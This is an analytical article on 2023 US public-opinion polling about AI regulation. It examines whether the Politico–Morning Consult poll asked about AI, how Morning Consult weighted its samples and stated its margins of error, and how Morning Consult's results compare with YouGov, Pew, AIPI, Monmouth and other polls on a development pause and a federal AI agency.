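# Politico–Morning Consult polling in 2023 and US public opinion on AI regulation

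## How the Politico–Morning Consult poll worked and what it asked in 2023

The Politico–Morning Consult poll was a national online survey of registered voters in the United States. The polling company Morning Consult conducted it and published the results with the news organisation Politico. Its early 2023 releases came out as artificial intelligence (AI) was becoming a political subject. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had 100 million monthly active users, according to Fox News' *Joe Concha predicts 'arms race' to weaponize artificial intelligence*. On 24–27 January, the online polling company YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about ChatGPT in a *Daily Survey* (2023), and 23% said they used AI tools very or somewhat often. By early 2024, members of Congress had introduced bills to require labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound)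 and to create a federal agency for AI, as the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. A regular poll from this period could show what voters thought about AI before positions hardened, if it included a question on the subject.

### The partnership

Politico has covered politics and policy since 2007. Morning Consult, which says it was founded in 2013, sells survey data to companies and news organisations. They announced their partnership on 28 September 2016 and published the first results that day in Playbook, Politico's morning email newsletter. Morning Consult (2016) had interviewed 1,253 likely voters on 26 and 27 September, during and just after the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It reported that 49% thought Clinton had won and 26% thought Trump had.

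Playbook's editors, Anna Palmer and Jake Sherman, wanted fast polls that went beyond "the usual horserace poll" of who is ahead. They promised questions on issues, political narratives and personalities. Adweek's *Politico and Morning Consult's New Partnership Makes Its Debut in Playbook* described a planned series of online-only polls that would run through the election and beyond. This origin helps explain why the 2023 questionnaires closely follow the week's Washington news. Three releases from January and February 2023 each drew on interviews conducted from a Friday to a Sunday, at two-week intervals, and the file of tables for the second is dated the following Monday.

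The end of the arrangement is harder to date than its start. The latest known release for Politico covers 24–26 February 2023. In March Morning Consult was still interviewing samples of about 2,000 registered voters, but it issued the results under its own name. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2303017* (2023) covers 3–5 March, and Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2303190* (2023), on Trump's indictment, dates from later that month. This is consistent with the arrangement ending or pausing in late winter 2023 but doesn't prove it, because Morning Consult had also run its own polls alongside Politico's, and no announcement of an end has been found.

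### How the poll produced its percentages

Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2302135* (2023), the release of 24–26 February, is a typical example. Morning Consult interviewed 2,009 registered voters online and published the answers as a long file of tables. Each table starts with the topline, the result for the whole sample, followed by the crosstabs, which break that result down by party, age, education, income, religion, past vote and other traits. For example, the topline shows that 44% of voters rated President Biden's handling of the coronavirus "excellent" or "good", and the crosstabs show that 77% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans did so.

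Morning Consult finds its respondents through opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have volunteered to take online surveys. Pew Research Center (2023) uses a probability sample instead, recruiting its online panel by drawing home addresses at random from across the country so that nearly every adult has a chance of selection. Statisticians can use those known chances to calculate how much random selection is likely to affect a result. Nobody knows how likely a given voter is to sign up for an opt-in panel, and people who sign up may differ from those who do not in ways that no one has measured.

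The main remedy is weighting, which counts some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. In February 2023 Morning Consult weighted on gender by age, education, race, marital status, home ownership, race by education, 2020 presidential vote and region. "By" means that two traits are matched jointly, so the weighted sample must have the right share of, say, Black voters with a college degree, not just the right shares of Black voters and of graduates. Between the launch poll in 2016 and the 2023 poll, the company dropped household income and added past vote, which guards against a panel that leans towards one party.

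Comparing this release with Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2302047* (2023), from two weeks earlier, shows the effect of weighting. Voters without a college degree make up 60.4% of both samples, and people who voted for Biden in 2020 make up 47.3% of both, because weighting keeps those shares constant. Party identification is not on the list of weights, and the share of independents fell from 25.0% in the earlier sample to 21.7% in the later one. Nothing suggests that voters changed their allegiance that fast. Differences between toplines from two releases may therefore partly reflect changes in the samples' party makeup, especially on questions where independents differ from both parties.

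### What the margin of error covers

Morning Consult states a margin of error of plus or minus 2 percentage points. The standard formula for a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence: in 95 samples out of 100, chance alone would move the result by no more than this. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With *p* at 0.5 the formula shrinks to 0.98/√*n*, and 0.98/√2009 comes to 0.0219, or about 2.2 points, which Morning Consult rounds to 2.

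That figure applies to the whole sample. For the 436 independents in the release, the margin is about 4.7 points (0.98/√436). So when 41% of them call Biden's handling of the coronavirus "poor", the share among all independents could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 46%. The margin is 3.4 points for the 829 Democrats and 3.6 for the 744 Republicans, and a gap between the two parties is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about 5 points. The tables include groups as small as 50 students, where the margin is close to 14 points. These group sizes are weighted counts, so the number of people Morning Consult interviewed in each group may be somewhat different.

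Even for the full sample, a margin of 2 points is somewhat low. The simple formula ignores weighting, which makes estimates less stable because a few heavily weighted people can shift the total. Other pollsters publish wider margins than the formula gives. AP-NORC (2023), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,068 adults in January 2023 and reported a margin of 4.2 points, while the formula gives 3.0 (0.98/√1068). YouGov reported 3.7 points for the 1,000 people in its *Daily Survey*, while the formula gives 3.1. If Morning Consult's margin grew in the same proportions, it would be between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

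The margin of error covers only random sampling error. In the release of 10–12 February, 47% of voters said they had watched Biden's State of the Union address, with a margin of 2 points. That margin does not account for the possibility that some respondents misremembered, or that a panel of volunteers follows politics more closely than other voters do. It also does not cover the effects of question wording and order, which matter a great deal on a subject as new to most people as AI was in 2023.

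### What Politico's releases asked

Four releases that Morning Consult prepared for Politico between December 2022 and February 2023 have full lists of their tables. None of the 198 question tables listed has a title that mentions AI, ChatGPT or chatbots.

| Release | Interviews | Registered voters | Question tables | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #2212146 | 16–19 December 2022 | 2,001 | 61 | Trust in the parties, priorities for Congress, coronavirus, Twitter, foreign social media |
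| #2301147 | 27–29 January 2023 | 1,977 | 45 | Coronavirus, gun laws, Trump's Meta accounts, classified documents, policing |
| #2302047 | 10–12 February 2023 | 2,005 | 50 | Biden's character, the State of the Union address, the Republican reply |
| #2302135 | 24–26 February 2023 | 2,009 | 42 | Coronavirus, the debt ceiling, the Republican nominee, mental competency tests for candidates |

Some of the 198 titles give only the opening words of a question, such as "Which of the following comes closest to your opinion?" or "Generally speaking, would you say you are more concerned about..." The questions around them are about the coronavirus, the economy, guns, policing, the debt ceiling, party unity in Congress and the mental fitness of candidates, so these are unlikely to be about AI, though the titles alone cannot rule it out. Another Politico file from the same winter, Morning Consult (2023),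 is not included in the 198 and covers the January 6 attack on the Capitol and events that shaped voters' worldview, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

The technology questions in these polls that winter were about social media. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2212146* (2022), from about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, asked about Elon Musk's release of internal Twitter documents and his suspension of several journalists from the platform. It also asked how much voters had heard about a bill to ban TikTok, and whether Congress should ban platforms based in Russia and China on government devices or nationwide. In January, Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2301147* (2023) asked voters about Meta's plan to restore Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts.

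The closest item to a question on AI policy is in the December release. Morning Consult gave voters twelve possible priorities for Congress, from a healthcare bill to student debt relief, and one of them was "Regulating tech companies". The answers are not good evidence of early support for regulating AI. Twitter, TikTok and Facebook were in the news every day in mid-December 2022, and nothing in the wording suggested that "tech companies" might include the makers of chatbots.

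By the end of February the questionnaire had moved to other subjects. Voters answered questions about how well they understood the debt ceiling, which party they would blame for a default, and how important it was that the 2024 Republican nominee be under 70, under 50, or a political outsider. They also answered questions about a mental competency test for presidential candidates, in one version only for those older than 75 and in another for candidates of all ages. These were natural choices for a newsletter about Washington, with a default looming and two elderly men likely to run for president. They also show how little room such a poll had for a subject the parties were not yet fighting over.

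The research group AI Impacts keeps a list, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which had 45 surveys when last updated in January 2024. Its entries from January to August 2023 include a Morning Consult poll for the news site Axios but none for Politico. The list is not restricted to surveys devoted to AI, since it includes Fox News polls of registered voters and a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, so an AI question in a general political poll had a fair chance of being included. But AI Impacts chose surveys that it considered high in quality and that dealt with AI's future or with policy, so it could have left out a single passing question, such as whether respondents had heard of ChatGPT.

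Present evidence therefore does not support attributing any 2023 AI result jointly to Politico and Morning Consult. It remains unclear whether the partners asked about AI in any release after February.

### Whose poll is it?

Morning Consult's polls are easy to misattribute because the company used one template for many clients. Over the weekend of 10–12 February 2023, it ran two polls of registered voters at once. Politico's had 2,005 respondents. The other, *National Tracking Poll #2302046* (2023), had 2,009 and was Morning Consult's own. Both are headed "National Tracking Poll" and have consecutive numbers, and their method notes list the same weights and no sponsor. The clearest difference is in the file names, one of which contains "POLITICO RVs" (for registered voters) and the other "MC POLITICS ANALYST". Sample size doesn't reliably identify the company's own poll, since Politico's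 poll of 24–26 February also had 2,009 respondents.

The two series also shared questions. The poll that Morning Consult released under its own name in early March repeated, word for word, the twelve priorities for Congress from Politico's December release, including "Regulating tech companies." Anyone quoting a result for that item needs to check the date and the file before attributing it to Politico.

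Morning Consult may not have conducted every poll published under Politico's name. According to a method note reposted on a web forum, Ipsos (2023) surveyed 1,032 adults from a probability-based panel for Politico Magazine on 18–21 August 2023. The repost is a weak source, but if it is accurate, Politico was by then publishing polls from another company with a different method.

Morning Consult's 2023 findings on AI appeared under names other than Politico's. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), from April, carries the company's own name. Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023), from May, carries the name of Stevens Institute of Technology, and autumn polls such as the one behind Axios' *Poll* (2023) carry the name of Axios. All of these polls describe US adults, including the many who are not registered to vote, so their percentages would not be directly comparable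 with those in any Politico release on AI that turned up.

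## Morning Consult's other AI polls of 2023

In April 2017, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Morning Consult published a poll that asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI. According to AI Impacts, 71% agreed that there should be national regulations on AI and 14% disagreed, while 67% supported international regulations and 16% opposed them. Support for national rules was nearly the same among Republicans (74%) and Democrats (73%) but lower among independents (62%), according to *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017).

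Among respondents, 21% had heard nothing at all about AI, and another 27% had not heard much. Scherer, who writes about AI and law, concluded that support was broad but not especially deep, since only 37% strongly backed national regulation. Scherer also guessed that people more familiar with AI would support regulation less, but had no tables comparing answers to the two questions. A Morning Consult poll from April 2023 allows a partial check, but it did not repeat the 2017 question on regulation, so it has no figure directly comparable to the 71%.

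### The poll of April 2023

From 3 to 6 April 2023, Morning Consult interviewed 2,203 adults for a poll under its own name. Two thirds had not used any AI application in the past month. The questionnaire defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability "to perform any tasks that a human is capable of", and the AI singularity as "the point at which artificial general intelligence exceeds human intelligence". Given these definitions, 59% of respondents said they had heard a lot or some about AGI, and 41% said the same about the singularity.

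Morning Consult then told respondents that some technology companies had claimed signs of AGI in their products. It added that prominent people in the industry, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, had called for a pause until the risks were manageable. After reading this, 61% said that existing AI tools could definitely or probably pose an existential threat to humans. The question had no "don't know" option, so people with no view had to answer one way or the other. As many as 24% chose "don't know" on later questions that offered it.

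Morning Consult asked two questions about general concern. The first was "To what extent are you concerned about the current state of artificial intelligence?", and 58% said they were very or somewhat concerned. The second asked about "the future of AI innovation", and 64% said the same. Morning Consult then asked whether people supported or opposed four "actions to regulate artificial intelligence innovation".

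| Action | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pause on the development of advanced AI" | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| An international agreement on the use of AI | 59% | 19% | 23% |
| An international agreement on the governance of AI | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| The creation of shared safety protocols on AI | 65% | 13% | 21% |

The pause question left out how long a pause would last, who would enforce it and what it might cost. If the questions came in the order of the tables, respondents had also just read about the call for a pause and nothing from its opponents. A neutral questionnaire might have found somewhat less support. (YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, worded their own pause questions differently.)

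Support for the pause varied more by age than by party. It was 61% among Republicans, 58% among Democrats and 48% among independents. By age, it ranged from 67% among people aged 65 and over to 37% among Generation Z, the youngest adults. Another 38% of Generation Z opposed the pause, though the group had 251 respondents and a margin of error of about 6 points.

The sample leaned Democratic. Among respondents who reported voting for Biden or Trump in 2020, 58% named Biden, who won about 52% of the two-party vote, though some may have misreported their vote. Morning Consult weighted its polls for Politico by 2020 vote but did not do so for this one. The lean has little effect on the measured support for the pause, because Trump's voters supported it slightly more than Biden's did (64% to 59%), but it could distort results on which the two groups disagree.

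### AI users and everyone else

Morning Consult's article on the poll, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, emphasised that regular users of AI were more worried than other people and more supportive of a pause. The tables show 64% of weekly users supporting a pause, against 52% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The article suggested that users may have seen chatbots "hallucinate", or make up information.

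Most of that gap comes from people without an opinion. Only 8% of weekly users answered "don't know", compared with 30% of non-users. Weekly users were also more likely to oppose a pause, by 28% to 18%. Among people who took a side, 69% of weekly users and 75% of non-users supported a pause, a difference small enough to be chance. Similarly, 61% of men and 51% of women supported a pause, but support was 73% for both among those who took a side.

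However, about 40% of weekly users were "very concerned" about the current state of AI, compared with 18% of non-users. Leaving out the undecided narrows the gap only slightly, to 41% against 23%. Experience with faulty chatbots could be one cause, but people who follow AI closely may also be more likely both to try it and to worry about it. A single poll can't separate these explanations. Weekly users were also an unusual group, as about 71% of them were men. The poll gives little support to Scherer's guess, because familiarity went with firmer opinions in both directions and no clear drop in support for restrictions.

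### The Stevens comparison with 2021

On 25–27 April 2023, Morning Consult repeated a survey for Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey. Stevens's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had reported that 48% of 2,200 adults interviewed on 8–10 September 2021 thought the positives of greater AI adoption in everyday life outweighed the negatives. In the 2023 survey, also of 2,200 adults, that share fell to 38%, while the share who thought the negatives outweighed the positives rose from 29% to 36%.

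Sampling error can't explain a fall of that size. The margin of error for the difference between two samples of 2,200 people is about 3 points (2.1 × √2), or about 4 with a generous allowance for weighting. Morning Consult changed its weights slightly in 2023, adding gender by age and race by education, but that is unlikely to move a result by 10 points. The fall was steepest among people who had been most favourable to AI. It was 17 points (to 51%) among people with postgraduate degrees and 9 points (to 32%) among people without a college degree.

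Self-reported knowledge of AI hardly changed between 2021 and 2023. In both years 47% said they had heard of AI and knew a little about it, and the share who had never heard of it went from 11% to 12%. The 2023 slides mistakenly describe this 12% as "a fifth". The sponsor's documents conflict on whether everyday contact with AI rose or fell. The slides put the share who often interact with AI at 34%, down 2 points since 2021, while Morning Consult's infographic for Stevens shows it up 2 points from 32%. Either change is within the margin of error.

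So Americans became less favourable to AI without feeling that they knew more about it, though they were probably hearing more. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023) found that the share who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023. People can read many more headlines about chatbots and still accurately say that they know a little about AI.

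Two surveys taken 19 months apart are not enough to attribute the fall to ChatGPT. It was released between them, in November 2022, but the decline could have begun earlier.

The Stevens poll also asked how well regulated AI was at the time. The share answering "not well regulated at all" rose 7 points to 20%, while the share who thought AI was very or somewhat well regulated fell 5 points to 32%. These answers describe how people saw existing rules, and a respondent could think AI was poorly regulated without wanting more regulation.

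### The Axios polls of August and October

Axios sponsored two more polls, each of 2,203 adults. AI Impacts records that in the first, on 10–13 August, 31% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about the development of AI, or about 66% combined. Axios reported a combined share of 69% in the second, on 27–29 October.

Both polls covered the 2024 presidential election. In August, Axios found that 53% expected misinformation spread by AI to affect who won. Roughly a third said AI would make them trust the results less, including 47% of Trump's supporters and 27% of Biden's. By October, the share expecting misinformation to have an effect was 58%, a rise of 5 points, which is a little more than chance would normally produce.

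Axios also reported in November that the share who thought AI would harm trust in elections had grown from 35% to 41%. In the August article, however, the 35% was the share who said AI would reduce their trust in election advertising. If the question changed too, the two figures do not measure the same thing.

In August, a third of adults said AI could not be regulated effectively, more than the 26% who thought a new federal agency was the best option. In October, 44% of women and 23% of men said it was not possible to regulate AI. With about 1,100 people of each sex in a sample like this, a 21-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The two figures average about 34%, so the overall level had probably not changed since August.

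Jordan Marlatt, Morning Consult's lead technology analyst, told Axios that frequent users of generative AI were the most likely to think it had benefits and needed regulation. These users tend to be men under 35, which Marlatt thought explained some of the gap between the sexes. Uncertainty may also explain part of the gap. In the April poll, women were about twice as likely as men to have no opinion on a pause (30% to 16%), and some people who are unsure how AI could be regulated may say that it can't be. The 44% were judging whether regulation would work, so they didn't necessarily oppose it, and many may have wanted it to work.

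### Wide concern and low priority

The October poll also asked about 15 political priorities. Regulating AI came 11th, with 27% of adults calling it a top priority and 33% an important but lower one. Preventing a government shutdown came first, followed by reducing the federal deficit, reforming health care and stimulating the economy. Regulating tech companies came 14th, with 22% calling it a top priority. Axios, which thought the ranking might lead Congress to delay, headlined its article "AI regulation is not a priority for Americans". The headline overstates the result, since 60% called regulating AI a priority of some kind.

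Although 69% of adults were concerned about AI, only 27% called regulating it a top priority. Questions about concern or support measure which side people take, while the priorities question measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with others. The same person can easily express concern about AI, crime, drug prices and the deficit in one survey. Even if everyone who called AI regulation a top priority was also concerned about AI, at least 42% of adults (69 minus 27) were concerned but did not call regulation a top priority.

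Doubts about whether AI can be regulated may widen the gap between how much people worry about AI and how much they prioritize regulating it. About a third of adults think nobody can regulate AI, and those of them who worry about it have little reason to want politicians to spend time trying. People who rate regulation a low priority may therefore still be concerned about AI.

The wording of a question can make people look less concerned about AI. When Stevens asked people in April 2023 to name the one emotion they felt most strongly about AI, 25% chose concern and 16% said they had no feelings about it. Earlier that month, 58% had told Morning Consult that they were very or somewhat concerned about the current state of AI. Both results can be right, because mildly concerned people count toward the 58% but often give another answer when asked for their strongest emotion.

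Other polling also suggests that voters can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. When Fox News asked registered voters about 16 issues, AI ranked 13th even though 56% were concerned about it, according to AI Impacts. Particular rules can still have wide support. In October, 78% of adults wanted political advertisements made with AI to disclose how it was used. Voters were therefore unlikely to oppose such a rule or to punish politicians for failing to pass it.

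### Change over time

Put in order of date, the company's figures for 2023 seem to show concern rising steadily.

| Interviews | Published for | Subject of the question | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 April | Morning Consult itself | The current state of AI | 58% |
| 3–6 April | Morning Consult itself | The future of AI innovation | 64% |
| 10–13 August | Axios | The development of AI | 66% |
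| 27–29 October | Axios | The development of AI | 69% |

Wording probably explains much of the apparent rise. Respondents to the April poll were 6 points more concerned about AI's future than about its present, and "development" could suggest either. The August and October polls are easier to compare fairly, but their 3-point difference is about what chance alone could produce. Concern was high all year and may have grown a little.

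Using one company has an advantage because any constant lean in its opt-in panel towards heavy internet users largely cancels out when its results are compared. The lean does not cancel out if the panel changes, and in 2023 people who answer online surveys for rewards may well have taken up chatbots faster than everyone else. Morning Consult also drew a new sample for each poll, so its results show only net change. A 3-point rise in concern could mean that 3% of adults became concerned, or that 13% did while 10% stopped worrying.

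Polls by the same company can also ask different questions, since sponsors have their own interests. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) reports results from a June 2025 Morning Consult poll of 2,065 registered voters, conducted for the technology industry group. After learning about AI development laws, 76% preferred a single national policy and 24% wanted states to set their own, leaving nobody undecided. The 71% of 2017 and this 76% do not by themselves show lasting demand for national regulation, because the 2017 choice was between having national rules and not having them, while the 2025 choice was between national rules and state ones.

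## How the results compare with AIPI, YouGov, Pew and other 2023 polls

Morning Consult was one of many organisations that polled Americans about AI in 2023. By September, AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) had counted about 28 high-quality surveys from that year. Most people supported regulation and preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up, but the size of the majorities varied widely. For example, 41% opposed a federal agency to regulate AI in one January poll, compared with 14% in a different poll in July.

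### How the pollsters reached people

For Monmouth University's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023), interviewers telephoned 805 adults on 26–30 January, mostly by random dialling. For Fox News, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly interviewed 1,004 registered voters by telephone on 21–24 April, picking names at random from a voter file. Both polls used probability samples, as Pew did. Monmouth's margin of error, adjusted for its sample design, was 5.7 points.

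Like Morning Consult, YouGov uses an opt-in panel. It draws a random sample of people from a large Census Bureau survey and then selects panel members who resemble them. Its weights include the party each person reported before a fixed past date, so the party balance should drift less between polls than it did in Morning Consult's releases for Politico.

The think tank Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) used 2,444 responses from 14 April to model how answers vary with age, education, party and other traits. They then weighted the model's predictions by each group's share of the population.

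Online polls could understate or exaggerate concern about AI if their samples include too many heavy internet users and too many users of AI tools. Elsey and Moss found that people who rarely use the internet were, if anything, more concerned about AI. But in a YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

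Several poll sponsors had their own policy positions. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for caution, hired YouGov to survey 1,001 registered voters on 18–21 July. The progressive group Data for Progress polled likely voters in March, as Kacholia describes in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*. The polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,006 adults in September for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), which argues for curbing the power of large technology companies.

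### Six polls on a federal agency

These groups, and the research company Public First, all asked about a government agency for AI. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agency was the most popular policy idea in Public First's poll. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gives AIPI's result as 56% in support, 14% opposed and 30% unsure. The last column below leaves out everyone who took no side, so AIPI's figure there is 56 ÷ (56 + 14), or 80%.

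| Poll | Month and sample | Question | Support / oppose | Took no side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | January, 805 adults | Agency that regulates AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs | 55 / 41 | 4% | 57% |
| Dupont and colleagues | March, 2,052 adults | New FDA-like agency for new AI models: good or bad idea? | 50 / 23 | 27% | 68% |
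| Kacholia | March, 1,194 likely voters | Dedicated federal agency, after a description | 62 / 27 | 11% | 70% |
| Elsey and Moss | April, 2,444 adults | Should a federal agency regulate AI, as the FDA does drugs? | 70 / 21 | 9% | 77% |
| The Hill, on AIPI's poll | July, 1,001 registered voters | Federal agency to regulate the use of AI | 56 / 14 | 30% | 80% |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | September, 1,006 adults | Federal agency to regulate the use of AI | 62 / 38 | No such option | 62% |

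AIPI and Monmouth found almost the same level of support, 56% and 55%, but among people who took a side, support was 80% in AIPI's poll and 57% in Monmouth's. Much of that gap is probably because AIPI's online poll offered "unsure" as an answer, which 30% chose. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, and 4% did.

Vanderbilt's question is a closer match for AIPI's, because neither mentioned the FDA, but Vanderbilt offered only "support" and "oppose". Support was 6 points higher in Vanderbilt's poll than in AIPI's (62% vs. 56%), and opposition was 24 points higher (38% vs. 14%). If both samples held the same views and differed only in the answers they could give, AIPI's undecided respondents would have opposed the agency by four to one. That is plausible, since someone who knows little about AI may still dislike the idea of another federal agency. In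 that case, AIPI's 80% overstates support, because it excludes the undecided, who would mostly have opposed the agency. But the samples may well have held different views, since AIPI polled registered voters and Vanderbilt polled all adults, two months apart.

Comparing the agency to the FDA gives people a familiar model but has no consistent effect on support across these polls. Monmouth asked about an agency that would "regulate the use of artificial intelligence similar to how the FDA regulates" drugs and medical devices. Elsey and Moss used nearly the same comparison eleven weeks later and found support 15 points higher, a gap too large to be due to chance. Their respondents answered yes or no on a screen, while Monmouth's told an interviewer whether they were in favour or opposed. Between Monmouth's poll and theirs in April, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the original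 ChatGPT model, and technology leaders called for a pause in AI development. Elsey and Moss also asked about that pause, and if that question came first, it may have influenced answers about the agency.

The comparison to the FDA may have reduced support among Republicans. Monmouth found 36% of them in favour, while Vanderbilt, which didn't mention the FDA, found 54%. The two polls were much closer on Democrats (70% and 76%) and independents (56% and 59%). Elsey and Moss found more support for the agency among Democrats but no party difference on a pause, and they suggest that some people may object to FDA-style regulation in particular. However, Monmouth's sample included only about 220 Republicans, so the margin of error for that group is around 11 points.

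Data for Progress described the proposed agency before asking about it. AI Impacts considers the description neutral, but even a neutral description can make an idea seem more developed than it is. In the same poll, 55% of voters had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT, and 11% took no side on the agency. At least 44% of the sample (55 minus 11) therefore gave an opinion on regulating AI despite having heard nothing about ChatGPT.

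The six polls differ in their dates, populations, recruitment, wording, answer options and preceding questions. There are too few polls to separate the effects of so many differences. A pollster can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question within one survey, as YouGov did when it asked about a pause.

### A pause on AI development

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. It quoted their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" but included nothing from the letter's critics. It then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which 69% supported and 13% opposed.

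To test whether this had affected the result, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question on 7–11 April. With no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it (AI Impacts lists 58% and 23%). With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it, and with a version that added the critics' case, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7.6 points (5.4 × √2), so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

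Support under the original wording fell from 69% to 61% in about a week, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. One possible reason is that the letter was no longer news. The second poll also surveyed only citizens, rather than all adults, and asked different questions beforehand. People in the first poll had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while those in the second had considered nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI, which might have been expected to raise support for a pause. A question's context may therefore affect answers as much as its wording does, and in ways that are hard to predict.

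In July, AIPI asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research"; 49% supported it and 25% opposed it. The question added legal enforcement and set no time limit. In April, Elsey and Moss had found 51% support and 25% opposition with a question that presented both sides and offered a neutral answer. YouGov found 56% support for a six-month pause in June and 58% in August, close to Morning Consult's 56% in April. Apart from YouGov's first poll, support in all these surveys was between 49% and 61%.

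### More regulation or less

In two surveys eight months apart, Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited", or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, while "equally" fell from 46% to 36% and "more excited" from 15% to 10%. This is better evidence of a change than most comparisons between polls, because Pew kept the same wording and recruited both samples from its probability panel. The share who were more concerned had barely changed between November 2021, when it was 37%, and December 2022, although the 2021 wording was slightly different. Morning Consult found little growth in concern between April and October 2023, so much of the rise may have come in the first months of that year.

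On 17–23 July, Pew Research Center (2023) asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether, as chatbots spread, they worried more that the government "will not go far enough regulating their use" or that it would go too far. The first was the greater worry for 67%, and the second for 31%. TechNewsWorld reports that the first figure was 75% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans, counting people who lean toward each party. Pew did not offer "unsure" or "neither" as an answer. Because the question asked only which worry was greater, many of the 31% may still have wanted some regulation.

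Other polls suggest that few people wanted less regulation. In July, the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll offered registered voters only "more" and "less", and 79% chose more while 21% chose less. In August, YouGov asked citizens whether AI should be more regulated, less regulated or regulated as it was. AI Impacts lists 78% for more and 3% for less. When people had other answers to choose from, about the same share chose more regulation, but far fewer chose less.

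In May, the week after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked senators to regulate AI, YouGov (2023) asked 1,500 citizens how heavily the government should regulate it. AI Impacts reports that 35% said "heavily", 37% said "somewhat", 8% wanted no regulation and 20% were not sure. Among Democrats, 79% chose "heavily" or "somewhat", as did 73% of Republicans. "Somewhat" could cover anything from a labelling rule to a licence, so these similar responses do not mean that the parties agreed on any particular law.

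Fox News found that 76% of voters thought it very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39% were confident that it could do so properly and 59% were not. At least 35% (76 + 59 − 100) therefore thought federal regulation was important but doubted that the government could do it properly. Democrats and Republicans differed more on confidence (50% and 31%) than on importance (82% and 71%). Voters who wanted AI regulated might still oppose a new agency because they didn't trust it to do the job.

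### How firm were these opinions?

Many respondents had thought little about AI before a pollster asked. AI Impacts notes that fewer than 1% of people named AI the most important political issue. Elsey and Moss estimated that 72% worried about AI "only a little bit" or "not at all" in daily life, and warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" that people form on the spot.

If so, question framing should have a large effect, and on some subjects it did. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within roughly a century was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. In the first, respondents chose from six options, and 1% was the third lowest. AI Impacts considers such results misleading and suggests that many people may have no settled view. Monmouth found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good, while Elsey and Moss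 found 48% and 31%. Monmouth had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" and offered fewer gradations of good and harm.

Trust in AI companies shows a similar pattern. According to AI Impacts, 15% of respondents to an Ipsos poll in June trusted companies and groups developing AI to do so responsibly. In July, 48% of respondents to another Ipsos poll trusted "these tech companies" to keep their commitments to the White House. People may have been reassured by a specific promise, or may have tended to agree with whatever statement Ipsos presented.

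Polls by advocacy groups are also open to the objection that sponsors choose the questions and the results they publicise. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* says the institute's role is to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The release reports that 86% of voters believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. According to AI Impacts' list of the answers, that total combines "extremely likely" (28%), "very" (25%) and "somewhat" (33%), and the only opposing answer was "not at all" (7%). People who thought a catastrophe possible but unlikely had no answer that fitted their view. The release also contrasts the 72% who wanted to slow AI down with 8% who wanted to speed it up, but AI Impacts gives the second figure as 12% and lists the 8% under another question.

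Yet AIPI's policy results are not unusually favourable to its cause. Its figure for a pause was the lowest of those above. It found 64% support for a package of licences, safety tests and independent audits, while an Ipsos poll in April found 74% support for licences or certification alone. AIPI reported that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, close to the 83% who distrusted AI developers in Ipsos' June poll. Its choice of answers and publicity probably exaggerated voters' alarm more than their support for regulation.

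Selective publication is harder to check. AI Impacts cautions that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities might decide whether to release a survey after seeing its results. But Monmouth, Fox News and Pew also found more support for regulation than opposition, so selective publication by advocacy groups can't explain the overall pattern.

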